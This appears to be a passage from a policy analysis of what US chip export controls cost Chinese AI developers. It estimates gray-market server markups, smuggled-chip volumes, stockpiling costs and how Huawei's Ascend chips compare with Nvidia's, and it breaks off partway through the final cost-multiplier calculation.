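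Two things limit what a developer could have gained from this. A one-year contract for the 1,020 servers would have cost about $330 million, so the developer would have needed other work for them during the remaining nine months. The rents also came from owners who had bought their servers earlier. Someone who paid 7 million yuan for a server in April would have needed 37 months at that rent to recover the price, and would probably have asked for a higher rent.

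### The cheap A100s of 2024

In 2024 the controls did not seem to raise prices. GZERO Media cites rents for an A100 server of $6 an hour in China and $10 in the United States. The Chinese rent was 0.6 times the American one, so banned chips don't always cost more in China.

Rents for A100s in China could be low while buyers paid around $50,000 for an H100 in roughly the same period, because A100s could be in surplus while H100s were scarce. Many A100s and A800s had reached China legally before the bans, without any markup, and by 2024 developers who could choose wanted the much faster H100. The surplus could persist because American customers were unlikely to send their work to a data center in China to save $4 an hour.

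The surplus had ended by June 2026, when buyers were bidding for A100s again because they couldn't get anything better. At the 2024 rent, a server bought for $82,000 would take 19 months of constant use to pay for itself. The 2024 figures are good evidence that a ban doesn't necessarily make an old chip more expensive in China while there are enough of them, but weak evidence of what a training run of 10^26 operations cost at the time, because finishing one in 90 days would have taken about 70,000 A100s even at 60% utilization.

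### How far to trust the quotes

Nearly all the prices since September 2026 are asking prices, so buyers may have paid less or not bought at all. Caijing followed one broker who went to Shenzhen after hearing that 1,000 B300 servers were in stock, roughly the number needed for the run of 10^26 operations. He found 40 or 50 other middlemen outside a hotel where the owners were supposed to be staying, but no owner. After two months he had not completed a sale. One seller had a single server but would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery.

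Another broker counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses. By December, Fang reports, resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300s were out of stock and were steering customers to H200s, H100s and A100s. Prices quoted for B300s while they were out of stock are weak evidence of what buyers would pay.

The contract that Caijing saw on September 8 is better evidence. It set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery within four to eight weeks, at a time when sellers were asking more than 15 million for a server in stock. If the seller resold the server to somebody else, it had to return the money with interest and pay a penalty of 30%. The buyer could then have bought at the higher price and still have paid, on balance,

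15 − 0.3 × 10.3 ≈ 11.9 million yuan.

Ordering ahead should therefore have been cheaper than buying from stock, even if the seller was certain to break the contract. Avoiding a wait of a month or two can't explain a price gap of almost 5 million yuan when renting a server had cost 190,000 yuan a month in April. Either few people were actually paying 15 million, or buyers did not expect to receive the refund and the penalty. There is reason to suspect both. Caijing notes that courts may not protect a contract for goods of illegal origin, and a broker claimed that the servers in stock had all come from sellers who broke earlier contracts. In his example, a seller who had agreed to 7 million yuan could pay the 30% penalty, resell at 13 million and still make almost 4 million more than by honoring the contract.

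The price in early December also looks high compared with what a server can earn. At the American rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, a $3 million server would take six years to pay for itself. Trump has suggested that Blackwell chips could be sold to China in two or three years, once newer ones exist, and the markup would then disappear. An owner who expected that to happen in two and a half years, and to resell the server for $550,000 afterward, would need to earn about $14 per chip-hour around the clock to break even. A company that urgently needs a few servers might accept this, but a developer ordering 1,020 of them would have to be very sure of its plans.

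If the September contract was typical, agreed prices were about 31% below the quotes for servers in stock. Applying the same discount to $3 million gives about $2.1 million, a markup of 3.7. This is a rough estimate from a single contract, but a markup of 3 to 5.5 for late 2026, with a central estimate closer to 4 than 5, seems more reasonable than the headline figures.

Even that range comes from small orders. An importer's employee told Caijing that the more reliable suppliers sold B300 servers only in batches of at least 128. At the September contract price, one batch would cost about $200 million. The run needs eight batches, which would cost almost $1.6 billion. An order that large would probably push the price up further and draw investigators' attention.

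### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

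Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with chips diverted from the legal supply chain outside China. Publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of the diverted computing capacity had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. The result is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

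Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the first, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. They explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China, but also that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI counted between half and all of them. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg. When Nvidia took inventory, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 are in China. If they turned up elsewhere, the alleged total would shrink by about 40%.

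The second method starts from the number of sellers inside China. Journalists had found 70 to 100 in 2024, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others describing deals for thousands. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a reseller. This gives an estimate of 700,000, with an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

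The agreement between the two results is reassuring but weaker than it seems, because some of the same chips may appear in both and much of the second method comes from an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The final figure is a weighted average of random draws from both distributions, with more weight on the first. Averaging draws from such lopsided distributions raises the median, which is why 660,000 is closer to the second result despite its lower weight.

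| Estimate | 2024 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips, not much more than ChinaTalk's 378,000. The main difference is that Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, each of which counts as more than two H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation both support that assumption. All three estimates rely to some extent on the same CNAS model, so they are not independent.

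Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to Sputnik. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that the idea "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The indictments and Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed make a general denial hard to accept, but they do not settle whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips.

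Finishing the run of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 18,600 H100-equivalents, so the central estimate would cover 35 such runs at once. The difficulty is collecting enough chips in one place. One vendor told The New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. By 2025 there were larger sellers. The reseller Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of hardware in about three months, which would be 800 to 950 B200 servers at that summer's prices. A well-connected developer might therefore have assembled a cluster for the run in mid-2025 at a markup of about 1.5, so the 2025 price is a better guide to the cost of a large order than any quote from late 2026.

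Some clusters built in this period were large enough to be useful. A group of investors told Caijing that it had built a data center in Guizhou province before prices rose sharply, with about 512 H200 servers, 128 H100 servers and 64 B300 servers, and had rented all of it to one large internet company. If the three kinds of server could work together at 35% utilization, they would complete the run in a little under nine months.

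## Chips bought before each ban

A developer can avoid a gray-market markup by buying chips while they are still legal and storing them until it needs them. But this ties up money in advance, and the chips earn nothing while they sit idle. By the time the developer trains a model on them, newer chips also provide more computing power for the same money.

### What it costs to hold a chip

Suppose a developer buys a chip t years before using it and could otherwise have earned interest at a rate r. By the time of use, each dollar it spent has cost it (1 + r)^t dollars. Over the same period the price of a given computing speed has fallen. At the rate Cottier and colleagues used, an unrestricted buyer who waits pays only 10^(−0.14t) times as much. If the chip sits idle the whole time, buying early is therefore as expensive as buying on time at a markup of

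(1 + r)^t × 10^(0.14t).

For one year at 8% interest, this is 1.08 × 1.38 = 1.49. The table applies it to a server that costs $500,000 today. The last column again assumes a server share of 71%.

| How the developer gets the server | Cost at the time of use | Ratio to unrestricted price | Premium on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, unrestricted | $362,000 | 1.00 | – |
| 12 months early, left idle | $540,000 | 1.49 | 35% |
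| On time, at a markup of 1.5 | $543,000 | 1.50 | 36% |
| On time, at a markup of 5 | $1,811,000 | 5.00 | 284% |

Buying a server a year early costs about as much as paying 1.5 times the normal price later, and less than a third as much as paying 5 times the normal price. To avoid paying 5 times the normal price, it would be worth buying a server up to four years early and leaving it idle. The cost of buying early depends much less on the interest rate than on how fast prices fall. Buying a year early costs 1.42 times the normal price at 3% interest and 1.59 times at 15%.

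A buyer unsure whether a ban is coming has to weigh the $178,000 it would lose by buying early if no ban came against what it would save if one did. If it expects a ban to lead to a markup of 5, buying early pays off when the chance of a ban is above 12%. For a markup of 1.5, the chance would have to be above 98%.

Few companies leave good chips idle, though. At the late-2025 rent of $41.24 an hour, a B300 server would earn $361,000 a year. Even if half of that went to electricity, buildings and staff, the rest would cover the extra cost of buying early. Holding chips can also cost nothing when their price rises, as the price of B300 servers did in the United States between late 2025 and April 2026.

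A developer that stockpiled chips before a ban needs less cash for a training run, but the run's opportunity cost is no lower, because the developer could instead sell the chips at the higher post-ban price.

### High-Flyer's A100s

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, built the best-known stock of chips before any ban. Patel and colleagues say it bought 10,000 A100s in 2021. CSIS, citing the Financial Times, says it had more than 10,000 by mid-2022 and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centers. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had that many A100s.

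High-Flyer wanted the chips for trading and larger experiments, so the chips earned money from the start and cost little or nothing to hold. At 40% utilization, 10,000 A100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about a month, but would need two and a half years for the run of 10^26 operations.

### The A800 and H800 orders of 2023

By August 2023 Chinese companies expected tighter rules. Data Center Dynamics reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of Nvidia chips for that year, mainly A800s, as part of about $5 billion of Nvidia orders. The other $4 billion was due in 2024. Some of this was probably ordinary business. Nvidia responded that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centers and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

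The US government moved Nvidia's deadline up from November 16 to October 23, which left buyers six days after the rule's publication, instead of a month, to get their chips shipped, according to dates in TechNode (2023). Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 but that more than $5 billion of later orders faced cancellation. If the August figures are right, only about a fifth of the $5 billion in orders became chips that buyers could use.

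Even so, 100,000 A800s in a single cluster at 40% utilization would complete the run of 10^26 operations in 93 days. If the four companies split the chips equally, each would need about a year. China's total stock was larger because companies had been buying A800s since late 2022. CSIS puts Nvidia's total sales to China in the year to October 2023 at over $9 billion, although this includes chips that few people use for AI.

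Buying early saved these companies money. If a developer had left H800s idle from mid-2023 to mid-2024, a training run on them would have cost about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as on H100s, because of the holding cost and the slower links. The same run on the H20s that Nvidia was selling by then would have cost about 3.7 times as much as on H100s.

### The rush for H20s in early 2025

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a ban on the H20. They asked Nvidia to deliver about one million of the chips, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025, a source told Nikkei Asia. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025 (Liu, *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*). The popularity of DeepSeek's models had also raised demand for chips to run them, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune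 (2025).

The license requirement for the H20 came on April 9. For the quarter ending April 27, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the requirement and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments. The order and sales figures don't cover exactly the same period, but less than a third of the $16 billion in orders seems to have arrived in time.

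Even so, this was the largest stock that Chinese companies built up legally before a ban. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Analysts cited by Fortune estimated 2024 sales at about $12 billion, and adding Nvidia's $4.6 billion gives a similar total of $16.6 billion. In principle, the chips could have simultaneously completed almost 12 training runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days, but their owners needed many of them to run finished models.

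ByteDance had the biggest stockpile. Caijing valued it at about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) and found that Tencent and Alibaba had bought chips from ByteDance after the ban, according to Chen, in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*. If the whole stockpile had been H20s, ByteDance would have held three-quarters of all the H20s China imported. That is implausible because its rivals were also buying heavily, so the 100 billion yuan probably includes other chips or orders that never arrived.

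The holding-cost formula leaves out the risk that Chinese regulators will restrict the use of chips a company has already bought. ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, partly because it feared new US limits, but regulators later barred it from using the chips in new data centers. Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, reported that this left the company with a large inventory it couldn't use.

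### How long a stock stays useful

Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for the largest training runs. It counted from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time, measured by training computation. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. The true periods are slightly shorter because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it.

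A chip's useful life is counted from the release of its design, so a chip bought just before a ban may have little of it left. By this measure, the A800 and H800 are as old as the A100 and H100 they are based on.

| Stock | Design released | Legal sales to China ended | Release plus 3.9 years | Time left after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | October 2022 | Spring 2024 | About 18 months |
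| A800 | 2020 | October 2023 | Spring 2024 | About 6 months |
| H800 | 2022 | October 2023 | 2026 | 2 to 3 years |

The H20 doesn't fit this pattern, because it was too slow to be a good training chip even when it was new.

DeepSeek's V3, which came out 14 months after the H800 ban, fits the estimate for that chip. In December 2025 IFP found that developers had trained most of the recent frontier models on Hopper chips, and it expected those chips to remain useful through 2026. It also warned that future stocks could go out of date sooner, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year instead of every two or three years.

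Epoch AI's measure covers the largest models in the world. A Chinese developer training smaller models can use old chips for longer, and buyers in China were still bidding for A100s in June 2026.

A stock of chips can also become too small for the largest training runs before the chips themselves are too old. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing resources available for AI grow 4.6-fold a year. If the largest runs grow at that rate, a cluster that can complete one year's largest run in 90 days would need almost 14 months to complete the next year's.

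### Why a ban's full effect comes late

Suppose a developer's stock meets all its needs in the first year after a ban, but its needs then double every year and it has to buy the extra servers at five times the normal price. In the first year it pays no markup, so anyone measuring the ban's effect on its costs that year would find none. In the second year half of its servers come from the stock, so the average price is three times the normal price, and in the third year it is four times. The premium on its training runs rises from zero in the first year to 142% in the second and 213% in the third, although the rule and the gray-market price haven't changed.

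Many commentators made this mistake with V3. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which the October 2022 rule allowed and the October 2023 rule banned. V3's low cost is therefore evidence about the first rule but not much evidence about the second. CSIS attributes DeepSeek's success largely to the delayed effect of flaws in the 2022 rule. Former officials told CSIS that the US government knew by December 2022 that the A800 and H800 had undermined the policy, but it didn't ban the chips until October 2023. Patel and colleagues also see the delay as the main reason DeepSeek had such a large cluster.

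The chip shortage was already affecting DeepSeek before it released V3. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales right after a rule can overstate the rule's effect. Companies that have just bought a year's supply of chips would order less for a while even without a ban, so part of the fall comes from the earlier rush to buy.

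### Companies that started too late

A company founded after a ban could not have stockpiled chips before it. High-Flyer spun off DeepSeek in May 2023, seven months after the first rule, but DeepSeek could use its parent's A100s. An independent startup founded that month would have had to buy or rent chips from companies that already had them.

How much a newcomer pays to use chips bought before a ban depends on whether their owners have any to spare. A newcomer could rent A100s cheaply in 2024 but had to pay the tripled price by June 2026. By then, High-Flyer's chips had long since earned back their purchase price or could be sold at a profit. Estimates based on companies such as DeepSeek and ByteDance therefore understate what the controls cost a new competitor.

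### Buying ahead in 2026

Chinese companies ordered heavily even though the January 2026 rule made the H200 easier to buy and left them no new US ban to get ahead of. They wanted more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report cited by Interactive Brokers. ByteDance alone planned to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on Nvidia chips, up from 85 billion yuan in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. At TrendForce's price of about $20,000 per chip, that would buy roughly 700,000 H200s, about as many as Nvidia had in stock.

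Most of these orders did not become usable stock. Shipments were still stalled in June, according to eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). At $20,000 each, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong in November would be worth $12 billion. With 8% interest and the usual loss of value, keeping them there would cost about $400 million a month, though the 2026 shortage may have kept their price up.

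In November, Chinese companies tried to rent computing power before a new rule could stop them. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported on November 12 that some had asked data centers outside China about reserving Nvidia chips, and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. The companies worried that a spying scandal around Jensen Huang would lead Washington to restrict remote access. The rule took effect a week after the report, leaving little time to sign contracts.

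Reserving capacity abroad also protects a developer less than owning chips in China, because a later rule can cut off access. Existing large rentals must be licensed within 90 days. In that time, a developer that already had 8,200 B300s under contract could complete one training run of 10^26 operations, but it couldn't count on completing a second.

Data centers that bought chips for Chinese customers now bear part of the loss. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect can still arrive until December 21, but the companies involved have since delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by SemiAnalysis's count, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The same data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, which would be about 1.2 million chips at the 10.2 kilowatts that an eight-chip H200 server can draw. Chinese developers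 will still be able to use these chips, unlike the rented ones, whatever Washington decides about data centers abroad.

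## Chinese-made chips

The US government can't stop Chinese developers from buying chips made in China, but its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit the supply. The main supplier is the telecommunications company Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The training run of 10^26 operations would cost about four times as much on Huawei's Ascend 910C as on Nvidia's B300, with a plausible range of three to seven times. This estimate depends on the 910C's price, the number format, and how much of the chip's peak speed a large cluster can reach.

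### Huawei's chips on paper

Huawei released the 910B in 2022 and the 910C in 2024. The 910C puts two 910B processors in one package. The 950 series followed in 2026 in two versions. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), the 950DT is mainly for developing models and generating responses, while the 950PR processes users' requests before the model answers them.

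Most of the figures in the table come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI article. The article lists 32 gigabytes of memory for the 910B, but the training version has 64. The 950DT's speed and interconnect figures come from Huawei's roadmap. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s.

| Chip | Peak speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Power | Price |
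|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 376 in FP16 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s | 400 W | $16,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 in FP16 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 540 GB/s | 700 W | $16,400–26,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 in FP8 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | – | $37,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 in FP16, 1,979 in FP8 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W | $25,000–44,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 in FP16, 4,500 in FP8 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,200 W | $42,000 |

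A developer who trains in FP8 on B300s would need six 910Cs to match each B300. The 910C has an 8-bit mode, but it handles only whole numbers, which works for running finished models but is poorly suited to training. The 950 series is Huawei's first to support FP8.

McGuire took Huawei's roadmap as a sign of decline because the 950 chips have a lower TPP (operations per second multiplied by bit length) than the 910C, at about 8,000 compared with about 12,000. This comparison is misleading for training, because a developer who can use FP8 gets a third more operations per second from a 950DT than from a 910C in FP16.

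Huawei's competitors are close behind. Cambricon's next chip, the 690, does more than 700 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and has 196 gigabytes of memory, according to a brokerage report cited by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

### Why published comparisons disagree

Blablová and Rahman found that the 910B and the H100 gave the same FP16 speed per dollar, using prices of 120,000 yuan (about $16,000) for the 910B and $44,000 for the H100, its original retail price. Large buyers paid $25,000 for the H100 in 2024, and at that price it gives about 1.7 times as much FP16 speed per dollar as the 910B. They also note that the 910B's slower memory and links make it less useful for large training runs than their comparison suggests.

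In October 2025, IFP put the per-dollar advantage of Nvidia's unsold B30A over the 910C at 2.9 times. In December, it calculated that Nvidia's H200 had 32% more processing power than the 910C and was 16% better per dollar. Both results fit a 910C price of about $26,000, which Blablová and Rahman's table also implies.

The gap between 16% and 2.9-fold has two causes. The B30A is a generation newer than the H200 and, at its reported price of $22,500, would have given about 1.5 times as much FP8 speed per dollar. IFP also measured the B30A by TPP, which credits it with its FP4 speed, then of little use in training. That raises the score by another factor of 1.67. Together,

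1.16 × 1.5 × 1.67 ≈ 2.9.

Without FP4, the B30A's advantage over the 910C would be about 1.7.

The H200 comparison, by contrast, understates the H200's advantage. IFP treated the two chips' 8-bit modes as equivalent, but the 910C's works only with whole numbers. If the H200 trains in FP8 and the 910C in FP16, the H200's advantage per dollar doubles from 1.16 times to 2.3 times.

Sources told Reuters in September 2026 that a 910C board cost more than 110,000 yuan ($16,400), up from about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of the year. This is well below the $26,000 used in the earlier comparisons. That figure was an estimate, since Huawei publishes no price, and large customers may always have paid less. At $16,400 for the 910C and $20,000 for the H200, the H200 provides 8% more FP16 performance per dollar and 2.2 times as much FP8 performance per dollar.

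### How much of the peak speed developers get

According to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C's peak FP16 speed is 76% of the H100's, so the share of its peak that it reaches is about a fifth lower than the H100's. The test appears to have measured how fast the chips run models rather than train them, so it is only a rough guide to training.

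Blablová and Rahman converted the same result to 593 trillion FLOP/s, about 80% of the 910C's peak. This is probably too high, because they took 60% of the H100's theoretical speed. SemiAnalysis had measured only 700 to 750 trillion FLOP/s on H100s, and 60% of that is 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of the 910C's peak.

If a B300 cluster reaches 35% utilization in training and a 910C cluster's utilization is a fifth lower, the 910C cluster reaches 28%. Huawei reported a similar figure, 30%, for Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Huawei's engineers know the hardware better than any customer's engineers do, so 28% is a fairly optimistic assumption for an outside developer.

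A larger cluster also breaks down more often. At 28% utilization, the run needs about 61,000 910Cs to finish in 90 days, compared with 8,200 B300s at 35%. If each chip, Chinese or American, stops the run once every five years on average, and each stop lasts ten minutes, the B300 cluster stops four or five times a day and loses 3% of its time. The 910C cluster stops 33 times a day and loses 23%, which reduces its effective utilization to about 22%. Spare servers and faster restarts would help, but the 910C cluster would stop even more often if Huawei's chips are less reliable than Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman describe the Chinese supply as high in defects and its software as prone to crashes.

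### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free software library. PyTorch breaks a model down into standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, and runs each one on the chip with a small program called a kernel. On Nvidia chips, these kernels are part of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, has its own kernel library, a compiler and software for communication between chips. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an add-on that links each PyTorch operation to the matching CANN kernel.

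A simple model may therefore need few changes to run on Ascend. The move is harder when CANN has no fast version of an operation, or when a developer has written its own CUDA kernels. DeepSeek's V3, for example, relied on communication software written for the H800's processor units. Engineers would have to redesign that software for an Ascend chip, which has a different layout.

CANN appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA. Blablová and Rahman report that developers complained about bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. They say Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFLYTEK to move the companies' training code to CANN and keep it running. Even a small project can need this kind of help. The developers of JuZhou 1.0, an image generator, trained it on 224 chips from Hygon, another Chinese chipmaker. Hygon's software is compatible with AMD's, but the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical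 Report* (2026) still describes "substantial software engineering" with the hardware supplier.

Ascend's software improved in 2026. On September 30, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main libraries, including those for matrix multiplication and for sending tokens between experts. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. The July study of running models on Ascend, however, found that the Ascend version of a popular program for running models matched only some of the features available on CUDA, and that the gaps varied from version to version. Both assessments can be right, because DeepSeek can write whatever kernels it lacks, while most companies have to wait for someone else to write them.

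Porting is a mostly fixed cost, so it adds a much smaller share to the cost of a large run than to that of a small one. If 100 engineers work on it for a year at $200,000 each, it costs $20 million. That is 16% of the unrestricted cost of the 10^26 run at late-2026 rents, but more than three times what DeepSeek's V3 run cost. A developer can reuse the work for later models, and DeepSeek's free libraries reduce the cost for other developers.

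### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have mostly avoided training on domestic chips. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 through 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reported to have been trained on Chinese chips was Spark 3.5, which the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK released in January 2024. Its reasoning model, Spark X1, also trained on Chinese chips, followed a year later.

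IFP says the Chinese government made DeepSeek work with Huawei, and that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run as a result, although it owned H800s and could rent Blackwell chips. This is good evidence that training on Huawei's Ascend chips was hard in 2025, since few teams are better at adapting software to difficult hardware. It doesn't show whether the chips, the software or a lack of experience with them caused the failure.

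Chinese companies had several successes with domestic chips in 2026. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese labs experimenting with them for earlier phases of training. One result was GLM-Image, an image generator from Zhipu. In July the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that it had trained without Nvidia hardware. The model beat one of Google's recent models on some programming tests, according to *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* (Udinmwen, 2026). LongCat-2.0 is therefore the best evidence so far that a competitive model can be trained on Chinese chips.

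*TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that China Telecom trained a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The engineers chose the model's design partly to suit the chip. For example, they tested whether fewer but wider layers would train faster on Ascend.

| Model | Developer | Date | Chips | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
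| Spark 3.5 | iFLYTEK | January 2024 | Chinese | Released |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei | 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | Completed at 30% utilization |
| Unnamed model | DeepSeek | 2025 | Ascend | Not completed |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu | 2026 | Ascend | Released |
| JuZhou 1.0 | Academic and industry team | June 2026 | 224 Hygon K100 | Completed |
| DeepSeek-V4, post-training only | Huawei-led team | June 2026 | 1,000 Ascend 910C | Completed |
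| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | July 2026 | Chinese | Released |
| Xing4 | China Telecom | November 2026 | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Completed |

A Huawei-led team claims to have post-trained DeepSeek-V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, attributes the claim to the Shenzhen government, and a technical report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), seems to describe the same work. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, but it started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Post-training usually takes far fewer operations than the training before it, so the project is less impressive than the model's size suggests.

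None of the training runs with a known chip count comes close to 10^26 operations. If China Telecom trained Xing4 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of 10^26. At 28% utilization, China Telecom's 8,192 chips would need 22 months to perform 10^26 operations.

In September 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, that DeepSeek and other leading developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and then run the models on Chinese ones. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) likewise described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

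### Yields, memory and foreign parts

A chip factory prints many processors on each silicon wafer, and the yield is the share that work. Export controls on equipment force SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, to use an older process than TSMC, and SMIC gets a lower yield from it. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC's version of the same process. IFP cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips and assumes 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell.

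Low yields reduce the number of chips much more than they raise the price. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 80 processors. At a 12.5% yield, ten of them work and each costs $1,000, so the two in each 910C cost $2,000. At a 60% yield, the two would cost about $420. The difference is about a tenth of the 910C's $16,400 price, but the lower yield cuts the number of 910Cs per wafer from 24 to 5.

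Memory affects the price more. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market, and the US restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese chipmakers have since bought more HBM on the gray market, where it typically costs several times the price elsewhere, according to Reuters' sources.

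The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, but in September 2026 the 950PR sold for over 80,000 yuan ($11,900) and the 950DT for over 250,000 yuan ($37,300). Most of the roughly $25,000 difference probably comes from the 950DT's larger and faster memory and from buyers competing for the few chips that have it. Reuters reported that the 950DT's price had risen 20% to 50% in two months, while The Straits Times reported a 60% rise.

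Older Ascend chips depend on foreign parts that Huawei obtained before the rules tightened. IFP reports that TSMC made 2.9 million processors for Huawei through 2024, in breach of US controls, and that Huawei stockpiled Korean high-bandwidth memory the same year. Those processors would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs. Every Ascend chip that analysts are known to have taken apart contained TSMC processors and Korean memory, so as of late 2025 there was no direct proof that China had mass-produced a complete Ascend chip.

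The 910C's price therefore partly reflects parts that Huawei bought at ordinary prices and can't replace. The 950 series uses memory that Huawei designed itself, though the company has not said who makes it. The 950DT's price may be a better guide to what training chips will cost in China once the stock of foreign parts is gone.

Subsidies also lower the price of a chip relative to its true cost. The Chinese government has invested heavily in SMIC, and Blablová and Rahman argue that such low yields make state support necessary. If the state covers 30% of the cost of a 910C, a chip that sells for $16,400 costs China $23,400. Shortages have the opposite effect, because they let Huawei charge more than its costs. Without Huawei's accounts, it is impossible to tell which effect is larger.

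### The cost multiplier

The calculation is the same as for the H20 and H200. The unrestricted developer trains on B300s in FP8, and the Chinese developer on 910Cs in FP16. At equal utilization, the three ratios are

networking: 4,500 ÷ 752 = 5.98

servers: 5.98 × 16,400 ÷ 42,000 = 2.34

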